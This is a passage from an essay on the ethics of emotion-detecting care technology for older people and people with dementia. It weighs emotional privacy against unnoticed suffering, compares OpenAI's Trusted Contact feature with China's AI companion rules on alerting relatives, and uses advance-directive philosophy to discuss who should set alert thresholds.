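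How long the robot waits before involving someone should therefore depend on what it asked about. Lai, Black and colleagues' program treats an unclear answer as urgent if it concerns a safety risk, such as a stove, and as a low concern if it is about watering plants. Similarly, the robot should call someone quickly if a person answers vaguely about chest pain, but it can wait if the question was whether she enjoyed lunch.

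Dementia makes answers less reliable, but a robot can't tell from a diagnosis when to stop asking. In Nagata and colleagues' study, people with mild dementia completed questionnaires about loneliness and mood. Some people can still report pain much later. In *Pain in severe dementia*, Pautex and colleagues (2006) tested simple pain scales with hospital patients who had severe dementia, and 61% understood at least one. Staff who rated pain by observation tended to underestimate it. A trained person was with those patients, so a robot might do worse. Saying that something hurts now is also easier than describing a month of low mood, so someone may still be able to answer questions about pain when she can no longer answer questions about depression.

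Once her answers stop being informative, the robot can offer comfort without asking anything. Carers interviewed for *Huggable integrated socially assistive robots* expected Hyodol's music to calm people and its soft body to appeal to those with advanced dementia, who rely more on their senses than on words, but these effects were not measured. The robot can also use a dim light or a familiar song instead of arguing about what time it is. But comfort may quiet someone without treating the cause. If the woman in the hall settles for a few minutes and then gets up again, the system should stop playing music and wake her daughter.

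### The case for leaving feelings alone

Suppose the system is right that the woman in the hall is sad, and that she is up because it is the anniversary of her husband's death. She does not need a doctor, and she may not want her daughter to know.

People normally have some control over who knows how they feel. They can hide their sadness at dinner, cry once the visitors have gone, and confide in one person but not another. A system that infers sadness and reports it takes away this control, which is called emotional privacy. Most objections to emotion detection weaken as the technology improves, but this one gets stronger because a more accurate system reveals more.

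Constant detection may also pressure her to hide her grief even in her own home. Residents monitored by QuietCare hurried in the bathroom to avoid setting off alerts, and a woman who knows that her doll reports her mood could similarly put on a cheerful voice for it. Her welfare worker would then receive a false record of good moods.

Sadness isn't always a problem to solve. Grief is a fitting response to a death, and a robot that offers a breathing exercise whenever a grieving person sighs treats the grief as a fault. One carer in Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino's focus group warned against treating an older person like "a pet that you are just trying to keep alive".

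Robert Perske gave a related argument its best-known name in his 1972 article *The Dignity of Risk*. He argued that overprotecting people with intellectual disabilities could deny them the ordinary risks of work, relationships and life in the community, and so part of their dignity. Extended to emotions, his argument would support letting a person risk a bad evening with nobody coming to help.

The extension works only for some risks. Someone who goes out alone risks a fall because she enjoys the walk. A widow may accept a miserable evening because she wants to be alone with her memories. But a woman lying in pain who can't call for help gets nothing in return for the risk, and she probably didn't choose it.

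### When silence isn't a choice

Privacy matters most to people who can get help when they want it. Dementia can take away that ability without ending the suffering, and quiet suffering is easy to miss because it doesn't disrupt anyone's work. Staff underestimated pain in Pautex and colleagues' study, and pain went untreated among Austrian care-home residents. These findings suggest that waiting for people to speak up would leave many without help. A nurse who recommends Hyodol told AFP that families might visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents, which would leave fewer people to notice what the device missed.

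A story from the same focus group shows why both arguments have merit. One man's father fell and couldn't get up for an hour. He didn't tell his son, but he later told his son's boyfriend. If the father had only been hiding that he felt low, his son might reasonably respect his choice of whom to tell. That choice is much harder to respect when the next fall could leave him on the floor all night.

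The argument for privacy is strongest for grief, loneliness, boredom and ordinary bad moods in someone who can still ask for company. A robot can tell her it is available to talk, but it shouldn't report her mood to anyone unless she has agreed. If she is low for weeks and starts eating or sleeping badly, the argument for privacy weakens, because depression can stop people from seeking help. Someone she trusts should then ask her about it, preferably before the robot reports anything to her family.

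The argument about missed suffering is strongest for pain, illness, thirst, needing the toilet and fear. Another person can often relieve these, and someone with dementia may be unable to explain them. A carer can check for most of them without discussing feelings, by offering a drink, a blanket or help getting to the bathroom. If the woman in the hall is frightened, the robot can try turning on a light or playing a familiar song first, but it shouldn't treat her silence as a wish for privacy.

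A woman with advanced dementia who cries quietly most evenings is a harder case. She may be grieving or have a toothache. Someone should check for pain and illness, even though she hasn't asked. If they find nothing, a carer can sit beside her for a while and leave if she turns away.

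## ChatGPT's Trusted Contact and China's companion rules: when to alert someone else

If the woman in the hall tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the case for keeping her feelings private becomes much weaker. People may still disagree about whom to tell, how sure the provider should be first, and whether to warn her. In May 2026, OpenAI added Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature that lets adults choose someone for the company to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide. China's rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when the user's life is in danger.

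Both systems rely mainly on what people type or say. Someone's plain statement that she intends to kill herself is much better evidence than pacing or a frown. But people also mention suicide when they are writing a novel, worrying about a friend or exaggerating how bad their day was, so software can misread them.

### How Trusted Contact works

The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings, such as a friend, relative or carer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that person gets an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can choose someone else. Either the user or the contact can end the arrangement later.

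From then on, software checks the user's conversations for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. If it flags one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify her contact, encourages her to reach out first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then aims to look at the case in under an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. The message gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in and links to advice on difficult conversations, but leaves out what the user wrote.

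OpenAI's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describes the trigger more narrowly than the May announcement did, referring to suicide rather than self-harm. If that is a real change, a user who talks about hurting herself without wanting to die may no longer set off an alert. The help page also says that the feature is not an emergency service and that contacts aren't responsible for keeping the user safe.

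A ChatGPT user gives permission for alerts when she nominates her contact, so she isn't asked again when a conversation is flagged. This lets her decide while she is well what should happen if she becomes unwell. But she can remove the contact at any time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether doing so after a warning would stop the notice. If removing the contact does stop it, someone determined to die could cancel the alert in a few seconds; otherwise, the user has less control than the settings suggest.

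### A million people a week

OpenAI estimated in autumn 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Australian Psychological Society put this at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), from the American broadcaster NPR, used a later figure of 900 million users and got 1.35 million. Many of the people counted will never attempt suicide, and the estimate leaves out anyone who hides their plans from the chatbot.

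Reviewers only need to see flagged users who have a trusted contact. The table shows how many reviewers OpenAI would need if software flagged everyone counted in NPR's figure once a week, each review took ten minutes, and each reviewer worked 40 hours a week.

| Share of users with a contact | Reviews per week | Reviews per hour | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,350,000 | 8,036 | 5,625 |
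| 10% | 135,000 | 804 | 563 |
| 1% | 13,500 | 80 | 56 |

OpenAI would need even more people to meet its one-hour target at busy times. It describes the team as small, so either few users have nominated a contact or the software's trigger is much stricter than the criteria used in the estimate. The company told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no number.

If many more people signed up, OpenAI would have to hire reviewers, let users wait longer or raise the threshold. Care homes face the same problem when staff get more alerts than they have time to answer. A company that raised the threshold to match its staffing would miss more people in danger, though nobody had decided that this was acceptable.

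### Who gets the false alarms

Human review protects the contact from many false alarms, but it does less for the user. Suppose a million users have a contact and 1,500 of them, or 0.15%, show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The software flags 90% of those 1,500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Reviewers then approve 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones. These error rates are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its own.

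| | Users showing signs | Other users | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT warns the user | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| OpenAI notifies the contact | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The reviewers stop about 9,500 needless notices and wrongly stop 135 justified ones. On balance, this seems good for the contacts, who might otherwise learn to ignore the messages. But nearly 10,000 users have already read that ChatGPT may tell their mother or best friend about them. Some will find this reassuring or not mind, but others may stop confiding in it, as psychiatric patients hid symptoms to avoid their families' questions.

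OpenAI could avoid most of these warnings by having people review the conversation first, but strangers would then read intimate messages before the user knew about it. According to the help page, a conversation now goes to reviewers for this purpose only after the user has received the warning. This order is probably better if the software makes few mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 instead of one in 100, only about 1,000 people in the example would get a needless warning.

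There are no published figures on how many notices OpenAI has sent, how many were mistaken or what contacts did next. OpenAI acknowledges that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". To find out whether the feature helps, researchers would need to know not only how many notices were sent but also whether contacts got in touch and whether users felt safer or more exposed afterwards.

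### The people who never sign up

In September, an NPR reporter found that neither she nor several other ChatGPT users had ever seen a message about Trusted Contact (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). A colleague opened a new account and didn't get one either. When the reporter asked ChatGPT's voice version about the feature, it said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature didn't yet work by voice. In typed conversations, ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up if someone seems to be struggling with suicidal thoughts.

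That is late to start, because the contact has up to a week to accept, and ChatGPT has nobody to notify until they do. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

Psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts. They wanted to choose someone to be contacted in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside tried setting up Trusted Contact and found it simple, but thought it might have been harder if she had been very upset.

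Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, is less sure that Trusted Contact will reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. People seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, which gives them a reason not to nominate anyone. A clinician can work through that belief with them and help them decide whom to ask, but Lockman doubts a chatbot can. She still sees the feature as another opportunity for human support.

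Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, died by suicide in February 2025, before Trusted Contact existed. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist didn't know that she was suicidal. Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had used as a therapist called Harry. ChatGPT had recommended an American crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called.

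An alert to her parents might have helped, but under OpenAI's system she would first have had to nominate one of them. An opt-in feature may therefore be least useful to people who hide the most. Requiring everyone to name a contact would reach more of these people, but some would name whoever came to mind, and a few would name the person who was hurting them.

Teenagers have less choice, because OpenAI already alerts parents with linked accounts to signs of acute distress. In July it said it would also notify them if their child broke its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). There may be good reasons for that, but it serves a different purpose from getting help to a distressed child. If an adult nominates her daughter to receive suicide alerts, OpenAI should ask her again before sending the daughter anything else.

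### What China requires

Five Chinese agencies issued the companion rules, called the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes an unofficial English translation. The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer continuous emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, general question-answering, work assistants and education, unless these also involve such interaction.

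Article 13 requires a provider that discovers a user has "extreme emotions" to promptly generate comforting content and encourage the user to seek help. The provider must alert someone else only if the user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, or is in another situation that threatens life and health. It must then intervene with suitable help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

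A major financial loss also triggers contact with the family, whether it has already happened or is about to. This could protect an older woman who tells her AI companion that she is sending her savings to a man she has never met, because a quick call to her son might stop the transfer. If the money has already gone, an immediate call would do less good. She may also be ashamed and want to decide for herself when to tell him, so her privacy deserves more weight.

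The rules set no numerical threshold and don't define extreme emotions. One provider could alert a family after any mention of wanting to die, while another waited for a stated plan, and both could argue that they were complying. In discussing the draft, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, expected national standards to fill in such details. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that a technical committee had already asked for submissions on an accompanying standard.

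It is also unclear which chatbots the rules cover. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on that committee, under which a conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three tests: the software actively recognises emotion, the result affects its replies, and its style is consistently empathetic. A general chatbot that someone used as a therapist could then come under the rules, even if its maker sold it as a work assistant. This would matter for someone like Rottenberg, who confided in a general-purpose product.

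Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives a modest maximum fine of 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which would worry a large company more. Providers must protect privacy, but the rules set no limit on false alarms. A provider worried about punishment after a death therefore has a reason to set a low threshold for contacting families.

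### What the final rules dropped

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The differences are clear from the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

| | December 2025 draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| A user speaks explicitly of suicide | A human operator takes over, and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider helps and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
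| Emergency contacts | Providers must collect them from minors and older users | Providers must collect "necessary information" such as age, guardians or emergency contacts |
| Danger to property | The provider tells an older user's emergency contact | The provider tells any user's guardian or emergency contact if the loss is major |
| Simulated relatives | Providers may not offer them to older users | Providers may not offer them to minors |

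The final wording on emergency contacts covers users of any age, but it doesn't clearly require every adult to name one. If a 78-year-old leaves the box empty and the provider accepts this, the provider will have nobody to call. The draft would have prevented this for older users, but it would also have treated them all as needing extra supervision.

Some older people would have trouble naming an emergency contact. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half live without their children, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Hefei's door-sensor programme can send a community worker, but the companion rules don't provide a substitute for people who have no contact.

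The change on simulated relatives is harder to judge. A widow who knows she is talking to software may find comfort in a voice like her husband's, and her age alone is a poor reason to forbid it. But someone with dementia might tell a simulated son that her chest hurts, believe her real son now knows, and so have less reason to phone him. Providers must still tell users that they are talking to AI, but a user with dementia may forget this within minutes.

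### When a stranger joins the conversation

The draft's requirement that a human operator take over was appealing because, as Wilcox told NPR, someone who intends to die needs a person who is trained to assess suicide risk and can get them into care. A daughter who gets a text message from OpenAI usually isn't trained to do this.

According to Singer and Sheehan, the scholar Jeremy Daum argued that suddenly bringing another person into a conversation the user thought was private could make matters worse. This worry is serious because a user who has just admitted something to a chatbot because it isn't human may feel tricked, close the app and tell nobody else. The intrusion could be especially frightening for someone whose illness involves a fear of being watched.

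The requirement would also be hard to staff. A service of ChatGPT's size would need about 25,000 full-time operators to spend 45 minutes with each of 1.35 million people a week. China's regulator dropped the requirement, which Geopolitechs treats as one of several changes that made the rules more practical.

Dropping it means a stranger won't suddenly join the conversation, but it leaves users without a guaranteed trained person to talk to. Trusted Contact doesn't provide one either, because its reviewers assess the conversation without joining it. A better design would ask the user, "Would you like to talk to a trained person now?" and connect her only if she says yes. That would meet most of Daum's objection, since nobody would join unannounced. If she says no and seems to be in immediate danger, the provider would still have to decide whether to alert someone.

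### The case for a legal duty

American state laws are more limited than China's. New York's companion law requires services to detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm William Fry. California's requires a protocol that includes such referrals, as King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) explains. In both states, the referral goes to the user, who decides whether to call. California also lets people sue for damages, and Singer and Sheehan contrast this reliance on lawsuits with China's more detailed instructions and central oversight.

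*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), a Chinese comparison of the draft with the two state laws, traces the difference to how each country sees the user. In Xin's account, the American laws treat users as free to choose their own relationships with AI, and the laws intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to protect them through their social relationships. Calling the family fits that approach well if the family is supportive.

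The best argument for a duty is that a voluntary safeguard depends on a company offering it, advertising it and paying for enough reviewers. NPR had difficulty finding Trusted Contact, which shows how weakly a company can promote such a safeguard. If a chatbot fails to recognize that a user is suicidal, most of the harm falls on the user and their family, so the company may spend too little on preventing it. Sofi (2026) defends the draft in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, citing American cases that exposed the risks of chatbots, particularly for adolescents.

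A duty to notify can also do harm that a count of lives saved after alerts would miss. Some people talk to a chatbot because they believe it won't tell anyone. If they learn that it must call their family, they may stop mentioning suicide or move to a service that ignores the rules. Nobody has measured how often this happens. China's providers must file safety assessments covering how they identify and respond to emergencies, but the rules don't require them to publish error rates.

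It is easier to justify requiring providers to prominently offer every adult a trusted contact before any crisis, and to publish how often the alerts are wrong. This would address much of the neglect without forcing anyone to name a relative. It would still miss people who decline the offer. For them, the argument for China's approach is stronger, at least when they have stated a clear intention to die.

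### "I don't want to be here any more"

Suppose the woman in the hall says this to a chatbot. She may want to die, or to go back to a house she left 50 years ago. Her daughter might know immediately which she means, but a reviewer who has never met her could easily get it wrong. The two systems would handle her words differently.

| | Trusted Contact | China's final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the contact? | The user, if she wants one | The user gives details when registering, and the contact may be a guardian |
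| Who defines the trigger? | OpenAI | The government in general terms, and the provider in practice |
| Does a person check first? | Yes | The rules don't require it |
| Does the user get a warning? | Yes, before the review | The rules don't require it |
| What does the contact learn? | That suicide came up in a worrying way | The rules don't specify |

If OpenAI's reviewers thought a mother with early dementia might be suicidal, the daughter she had nominated as her contact would get a notice without the sentence that prompted it. This protects the mother's privacy, but without those words her daughter may not recognise a misunderstanding. Someone with early dementia might reasonably want her contact to see the flagged sentence, and OpenAI could offer this choice when she nominates the contact.

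Under China's rules, her sentence might not count as a clear expression of suicidal intent. The provider could then respond with comforting words alone, which would be fine if she were homesick but a serious failure if she were suicidal. But the Chinese rules also cover other dangers, whereas Trusted Contact responds only to talk of suicide. If she said that she had chest pain or had left the gas on, this could count as a threat to life or health.

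Trusted Contact would suit her best if she set it up soon after her diagnosis, while she could still choose someone and discuss with them what they should do. Even then, it might not help her later. She may become unable to type while she can still talk, and as of September the feature didn't work by voice. She can have only one contact, who may be a husband her age whose own health is failing. And if she has forgotten the arrangement, a message saying that ChatGPT may notify him could frighten or anger her.

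China's rules don't depend on her remembering to turn anything on, and they allow for a guardian if she can no longer choose. But they base special protection on age, which is a poor guide to who needs it. A sharp 80-year-old gets the extra guidance for older users, while a 55-year-old with dementia doesn't. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese social science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the rules for relying on a single standard to identify vulnerable people and propose also considering mental condition.

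That would direct protection more accurately, but the provider would have to know about the dementia. If neither the woman nor her family disclosed it, software would have to infer it from her conversations, perhaps from repeated questions or trouble finding words. She might then learn that she has dementia from a companion app before a doctor has told her.

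## Who should set the threshold when capacity to consent is fading

ChatGPT's users can choose who hears about a crisis, and some people would choose nobody. In a hypothetical case, Arthur told his family and doctor, when he was well, that no device should ever report his moods to his son, Daniel. Arthur is now 81 and has moderate dementia. He lives alone, with carers visiting by day, and is often frightened at night. A system in his bedroom estimates the probability that he is frightened, and it could message Daniel, who lives 20 minutes away. Arthur has forgotten that he refused, and he can't follow a discussion about whether to change his mind.

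Arthur didn't want Daniel to know how he felt, but he never said that nobody should comfort him. A lamp that comes on when he sits up, or a visit from a care worker, wouldn't go against his wishes. He also may not have imagined nights like these. Someone who says "don't tell my son when I'm low" may be thinking of a bad Sunday afternoon, not of sitting on the edge of the bed convinced there are strangers in the kitchen. But if the lamp doesn't help and no care worker is on duty, the choice is between telling Daniel and leaving Arthur frightened.

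### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the law's usual order of preference for medical decisions of this kind. If the patient left instructions, those should be followed. If not, the decision should be the one the patient would have made. If nobody knows enough to judge that, it should rest on what is generally good for a patient. By this order, Arthur's refusal settles the matter. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the entry, thinks the order fits dementia badly because lawyers first developed it for patients who had lost consciousness. Someone in a permanent vegetative state has no new wishes that could conflict with the old ones, but Arthur does.

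The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of earlier wishes. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he described two ways to consider a person with dementia, either as he is now or in light of his whole life, of which dementia is only the last stage. Dworkin later distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one cares about realised. An experiential interest ends when the person can no longer enjoy the experience, but a critical interest can last longer. Dworkin's view implies that it makes sense to preserve a sailor's beloved wooden boat for his sake even after he has died.

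Arthur's refusal could reflect either kind of interest. If he just found Daniel's worried phone calls tiresome, his interest was experiential, and it has lapsed if he now enjoys the calls. If he cared deeply about being a father whose son never had to look after him, his interest was critical, and Dworkin would still count it among Arthur's most important interests even though he has forgotten it. A family that wants to follow Dworkin therefore needs to know why Arthur refused.

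Dworkin thought a person's earlier wishes should override his current ones only when he has lost the general ability to act from conviction or a sense of who he is. Struggling with a complicated decision isn't enough. In mild dementia, Arthur's current wishes would still have authority.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected that a decision can affect only the present and the future. Someone can still comfort Arthur as he is now, but it is too late to satisfy the man he used to be. Dresser also drew on a theory that a drastic enough psychological change produces a different person, in which case the earlier Arthur would be making decisions about someone else's life. Dworkin held that the same person survives serious dementia.

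Dresser (1995) argued in *Dworkin on Dementia* that doctors should sometimes disregard instructions to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) supports limits on such instructions because advance decisions have shortcomings and because society has duties to protect people with disabilities. Slides published by the National Academies list some of these shortcomings. People tend to overestimate how much an illness will reduce their well-being, and if their instructions are binding, they can't revise them in a new situation. Arthur may have made a similar mistake by overestimating how humiliating it would be for Daniel to know, or by underestimating how frightening the nights would be.

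Jaworska's position lies between the two. She divides Dworkin's capacity for autonomy into the ability to value something and the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have lost the ability to act on his values but still have them. Jaworska argues that as long as he can value things, what he values now should guide his care, and the people deciding for him should help him achieve it. If Arthur still straightens his jumper and makes jokes whenever Daniel visits, he may still care about not seeming weak in front of his son. But if he now holds Daniel's hand and asks him to stay, he probably values something else more.

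Other philosophers require even less of Arthur. Seana Shiffrin argues that people's ability to control their own experience through choices deserves protection, even if those choices don't express settled values. On her view, Arthur's choice to push the phone away tonight would deserve protection. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires a person has now.

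Jaworska's position seems the most useful for Arthur, because people with moderate dementia often still care about things and his carers can try to find out what those things are. Applying it is demanding, because a terrified man at three in the morning may want anyone at all. How he behaves with Daniel over several calm afternoons is better evidence of what he values. The stakes are lower than in the cases philosophers usually discuss, which are about whether to prolong someone's life. Arthur's carers can try telling Daniel for two weeks and then stop, although Daniel can't unlearn what he has heard.

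### How the refusal changes the threshold

LookOut's formula needs another term, R, for the harm of going against the refusal. This harm occurs every time the system messages Daniel, whether or not Arthur is frightened. It doesn't occur if the system sends no message, so R doesn't cancel out of the formula as the harm of having a camera in the bedroom does.

Let B be the benefit of telling Daniel when Arthur needs help, and F the harm of disturbing Daniel for nothing. Telling him is better than leaving Arthur alone if:

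p × B > (1 − p) × F + R

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (F + R) / (B + F)

The table uses the same benefit (10) and false-alarm harm (2) as the example of the woman in the hall. The values of R are new and invented.

| What the family finds | R | Threshold for telling Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin: the refusal expressed a critical interest | 10 or more | Never |
| Dresser: Arthur doesn't mind Daniel knowing now | 0 | 17% |
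| Dresser: Daniel's arrival at night upsets him a little | 1 | 25% |
| Jaworska: he still cares about hiding his fears from Daniel | 4 | 50% |
| Jaworska: he no longer cares about that | 0 | 17% |

Dresser and Jaworska may therefore recommend the same threshold for a man who has stopped caring about the refusal. They differ most if Arthur still values his privacy but doesn't feel upset when Daniel learns about a bad night. Jaworska would give weight to the fact that he values privacy, while someone looking only at his present comfort would not.

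The refusal could also lose its force gradually. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people have less reason to be concerned for their past or future selves as the psychological links between them weaken. If R fell from 10 to 4 and then to 1 as Arthur's dementia progressed, the threshold would fall from 100% to 50% and then to 25%. But when someone has lost the capacities of a person altogether, McMahan would let the earlier self's interests prevail, at least in the case he considers.

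All these figures are based on Daniel being the only one who can help. If a care worker can reach Arthur just as quickly, also telling Daniel does much less good. If the extra benefit is 1 instead of 10, the threshold is (2 + R) / 3, which is 67% if Arthur no longer minds (R = 0) and 100% if R is only 1. Even a slight objection is then enough to rule out telling Daniel. Hiring a night care worker might therefore resolve Arthur's case even if the philosophical dispute remains open.

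### What older people want to control

The strongest reason to let Arthur set his own threshold is that he bears the fear, the loss of privacy and most of the consequences of a bad decision. Older people also say they want this kind of control. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 825 American adults, 60% of them 65 or older. Being able to pause a device when they wanted privacy was very or extremely important to 94% of respondents, and 84% said the same about trying a device before deciding to keep it. The survey also found that 67% wanted their main supporter to check whether they had changed their mind.

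About a quarter of the respondents had memory problems or had seen a doctor about them. Memory problems were not significantly linked to how much control people wanted. But the sample was 96% white, highly educated and very comfortable with computers. The survey also covered location tracking, audio recording and video calls, but not reporting moods. The closest item was audio recording to detect changes in brain health. Of the respondents, 58% would be at least somewhat comfortable if their main supporter did this, compared with 71% for tracking their location while they drove.

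Arthur may not be able to use a pause button now. He could forget what it does, or pause the system before bed and not remember having done so when he wakes up frightened. A pause that ends automatically in the morning would partly solve this. Someone could also set the device to pause whenever he has visitors, since the older people in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* particularly wanted to turn monitoring off to protect guests' privacy. They also worried that children who knew too much would bring up leaving home. Arthur may have refused for that reason. If so, a promise that the data won't be used to move him would address his concern better than a higher threshold.

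### Why Daniel shouldn't decide alone

Daniel knows his father, Arthur, better than a nurse or a software company does. But he would receive the reports that Arthur refused, so he has a personal interest in the decision. He may want the alerts for his own peace of mind, or dread them because he has to get up for work.

*Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology* (Berridge and Wetle, 2019) is the best direct comparison of parents and children. Berridge and Wetle interviewed ten mothers who received home-delivered meals and, separately, one adult child of each. The table shows how many were open to using each technology now or later.

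| Technology | Mothers | Adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors at home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about the technology, the child was the one in favour. All ten children thought their mothers wouldn't understand how the devices worked, but every mother explained each device correctly after hearing a short description. Nine children were confident they could persuade their mothers to accept monitoring, and seven thought it unimportant that their mothers fully understand it.

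Three of the children were already considering a camera and said it wouldn't affect their mothers' privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. The mothers and children defined privacy in nearly the same way, so explaining the word to the children wouldn't have helped. Most of the mothers also worried about keeping romantic relationships private. One told the interviewer that she was in love, which she might not have wanted a bedroom sensor to reveal to her family.

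Ten pairs are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and the study excluded people who appeared to have dementia. Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 people with mild to moderate dementia and their carers, which is closer to Arthur's situation. Carers consistently underestimated how much the person cared about autonomy, control, family, safety and not being a burden. Carers who underestimate all five can't correct this just by giving safety less weight.

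Relatives were also more supportive than residents when the British care company HC-One surveyed its homes in 2014 about visible cameras. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017) reports that 87% of relatives supported the cameras, compared with 63% of staff and 47% of residents. A home that consulted only relatives would overestimate residents' support.

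Some adult children don't want to monitor their parents. *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies* studied people without siblings who care for their parents from far away. One participant saw no need for privacy between relatives, but many put their parents' wishes first. *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* quotes a man who installed a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable when it showed her changing her clothes. Daniel might be equally unhappy to receive a message about his father's terror at three every morning.

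Daniel should therefore contribute what he knows about Arthur, including why Arthur refused, but someone who won't receive the alerts should decide whether Daniel gets them. That could be another relative, a family doctor or an independent advocate, as long as they have the legal authority to decide or can advise someone who does.

### Care staff, makers and buyers

Staff who see Arthur every day may be better than Daniel at telling fear from ordinary restlessness. They also have an interest in where the threshold is set, since a sensor can reduce their work or add to it. *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025) mentions an unpublished survey of 11 nurses on a Swiss psychiatric ward for older people. All 11 were open to using sensors and agreed that these could make work easier, especially at night, but their answers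 don't show what their patients wanted.

Lahr and colleagues want hospitals and nursing homes to make unobtrusive sensors standard in dementia care, especially for people likely to fall. Where a patient can't consent, relatives would help staff work out what he would have wanted. This approach is reasonable for a bed sensor that alerts staff before a frail patient falls, though false alarms are common. The article cites a ward where 32% of a mattress sensor's bed-exit alerts were false, and nursing homes where more than half of a radar system's fall alerts were false. The case for a system that estimates fear is weaker, because a nurse can see whether a patient is on the floor but may be unable to tell whether he was frightened a few minutes before she arrived.

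The article also concludes that these sensors don't raise a problem of harm in clinical practice, because they don't hurt anyone directly and staff presumably won't misuse the information. The patients who were frightened of Oxevision's cameras are a reason to doubt this, even though radar or a mattress sensor is less intrusive. The article's advice on responding to alerts is better. Staff should help the patient do what he was trying to do, rather than simply send him back to bed. If Arthur is on his way to check the kitchen for strangers, a care worker could walk there with him.

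Makers have the most data on how often a system goes wrong, since they can compare results from many homes. But as Lahr and colleagues point out, they also want to sell products and collect data, and their terms of use usually pass as much responsibility as possible to the user. A maker might choose a low threshold because it fears blame for missed cases and doesn't have to answer the false alarms, or a high one to avoid annoying buyers. Its main job should be to publish the error rates at each setting and let others choose the threshold.

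Sometimes a purchasing department has already chosen the threshold. At one of the English homes that Hall and colleagues studied, the deputy manager could order an approved £80 pressure mat without having to justify it, but an unapproved product required a full business case, even if it cost only £150. If the approved sensor has a single factory setting, nobody at the home can change the threshold for Arthur, whatever he wanted.

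When monitoring equipment is scarce, one family's demands may also leave less of it for other residents. In the same home, one resident kept falling out of bed, and his family wouldn't let staff put the bed against a wall. Staff therefore used two pressure mats, one on each side, although a care worker noted that the mats were expensive and most residents would have only one.

### Saying no in a care home

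Suppose Arthur moves into a care home, where a night worker can reach him in two minutes. Help comes faster, but refusing the sensor becomes harder. He can take off a wristband, and some of the poor adherence in studies of wearables may be refusal of this kind. With a ceiling sensor, his only options are to withhold consent or stay out of its range, as Lahr and colleagues point out, and he can hardly stay out of range if it covers his bed.

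A nursing-home resident who dislikes the sensors may have nowhere else to go, so the fact that he stays doesn't show that he agrees to them. Berridge and Grigorovich (2022), in *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies*, describe how limited the alternatives are in the United States. Medicaid covers about two-thirds of nursing-home residents. States must provide nursing-home care under Medicaid but don't have to provide care at home, and many people can't afford assisted living.

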